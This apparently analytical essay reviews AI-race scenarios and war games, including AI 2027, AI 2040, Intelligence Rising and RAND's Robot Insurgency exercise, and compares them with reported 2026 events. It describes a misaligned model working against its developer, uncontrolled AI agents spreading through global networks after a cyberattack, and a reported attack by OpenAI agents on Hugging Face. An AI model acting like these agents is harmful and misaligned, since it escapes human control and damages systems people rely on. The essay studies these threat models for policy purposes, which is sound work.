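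The AI Futures Project published two more scenarios in 2026. In one of them, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it, and it does something different with its misaligned model than in the earlier scenario. If the leading company paused alone, it would lose its lead to another American company before DeepCent caught up. That is a reason for a rule that binds every American developer, and the need to compete with China does not rebut it.

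AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July, is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios, the plan would slow research, make laboratories more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries.

### Games with players

A single team can miss what other people would do in the same position, so games give the decisions to players. In Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build very powerful AI, at least four teams play governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play. An independent interviewer asked the game's three lead facilitators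 about the patterns they had seen.

Technology companies in the games generally raced. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. American companies usually sided with Washington and Chinese ones with Beijing, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in all the games, which supports the part of *AI 2027* about such theft.

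Players found it hard to cooperate and usually did so only when a government imposed it, through nationalisation or a public-private partnership. Even after agreeing to slow down, many deceived one another. Yet the futures that turned out well almost always required competitors to coordinate. The facilitators became more worried about a war over AI and more willing to accept China "winning" the race, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries.

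Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe these patterns with words such as "generally" and "often" but do not count how many games ended in racing or cooperation. Even a count would be hard to interpret. The designers built the game around a race and wanted it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so players who raced were partly following the set-up. The facilitators were also reporting from memory, and people remember dramatic games better than dull ones.

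RAND's exercises focus on the first days of a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which was run four times with different groups of players. In each two-hour session, ten to sixteen participants played the president's most senior security officials, and a facilitator acted as national security adviser.

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits the United States, and the players must advise the president while nobody knows who is responsible. About a week later in the game, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control caused the attack. The agents have spread through computer networks around the world, and nobody knows their goals.

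The players wanted very different responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and those responses were incompatible. A government that retaliated against China in the first week could hardly ask Beijing in the second week to help clear the agents from the world's networks. Players therefore wanted a way to identify an attacker quickly. Many noted that AI expertise is concentrated in private companies, so the government might need to work with AI laboratories to understand the attack. It would also need information from whoever ran the affected networks.

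Relying on AI laboratories would be awkward if one of them had caused the attack. Hugging Face waited five days for OpenAI to come forward, about as long as the first stage of RAND's crisis. If OpenAI had kept quiet, investigating officials might have depended on the company for answers.

Smith and colleagues mainly recommend preparations, including backup systems for power and water, secure communications, and a plan for finding compromised machines and shutting them down. Many of these measures would suit either racing or cooperation, but a duty on network operators to share information would be a form of regulation. Smith and colleagues don't report how many groups preferred each policy.

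### What scenarios and games can show

War games can reveal trade-offs and help people examine unlikely disasters for which there is little other evidence, but they "cannot predict the future", according to *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The article adds that games run by and for the American government tend to be expensive, secretive and prone to hyperbole.

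RAND's four sessions are too few to estimate how often such groups would choose to race. If they did so only half the time, all four groups would still race about one time in sixteen. Smith and colleagues plan to look for trends once they have run a scenario enough times. But even hundreds of sessions would only measure how volunteers behave in a two-hour exercise, without voters, donors or a stock market to worry about.

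The finding about blame is stronger because it doesn't depend on how often an outcome occurred. Players found that they couldn't choose a sensible response until they knew who was responsible, which is a fact about their options. A story can also expose an assumption. *AI 2027* shows that a slowdown may depend on who sits on one committee, and readers can ask whether Congress would leave the decision to that committee.

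Critics also worry about a story's effect on its readers. When *AI 2027* came out, Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that making terrible outcomes seem unavoidable made them more likely. An official could read the story as a reason to start racing before China does. Kokotajlo and colleagues had written in notes to the story that it was a forecast and that they did not endorse many of its characters' decisions. They also invited critics to write their own versions, and later published *AI 2040*, the alternative they had promised. It is hard to tell whether the notes prevent the harm, since readers probably remember a vivid story more easily than the notes attached to it.

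### The imagined crisis and the events of 2026

Events up to early December 2026 can show whether governments and companies have been behaving as *AI 2027* assumes, but they can't confirm or refute the scenario's crisis, most of which takes place in 2027.

| *AI 2027* | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| China steals a model's weights, and the evidence is clear | American agencies accuse Chinese companies of copying models, "likely" with Beijing's awareness |
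| A whistleblower reveals that an AI is working against its developer | OpenAI itself reports that its agents attacked Hugging Face, and a researcher later resigns in protest |
| Officials join a committee that oversees the leading company | Six technology executives sign a voluntary accord |
| China seeks a treaty to pause AI | The two governments agree to hold a dialogue |
| One in five Americans names AI as the country's most important problem | About one in a hundred voters says AI drove their vote |

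Scott Alexander, a co-author of the story, credits it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) with predicting the rise of coding agents in early 2026 and "something like the fight over Fable". Fable is the Anthropic model that the June export order kept from foreigners. The closest event in the story is probably the clearance rule that pushes some foreigners out of OpenBrain. Alexander was judging his own team's work, and a prediction of "something like" an event is easy to satisfy.

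At the start of 2026, the AI Futures Project also acknowledged that a few companies were competing for the lead, whereas its original story had one company far ahead of its American rivals. *AI 2040* assumes that, without government action, superintelligence would arrive in 2030, about two years later than in the original story.

*AI 2027*'s treatment of China's position matters more for predicting the politics of a crisis. Its characters hesitate to stop because DeepCent, the fictional Chinese AI company, is two months behind. In 2026 the race argument was effective even though the best American models were well ahead of China's Kimi K3 at hacking, so the scenario may understate how hard it would be to slow down.

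The story may also be too pessimistic about company leaders. OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral while steering the committee towards a compromise that lets the company continue at almost full speed. In September 2026, Trump and Johnson resisted new rules, while the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI did not. Nobody can be sure how the executives would have reacted to a law that bound only their own companies.

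*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, dismisses Congress and the courts in a footnote as too slow, divided or deferential to stop OpenBrain, the scenario's leading AI company. This was largely right about Congress in 2026. But a court did limit the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, and the scenario gives almost no part to state governments, which had already passed binding safety laws.
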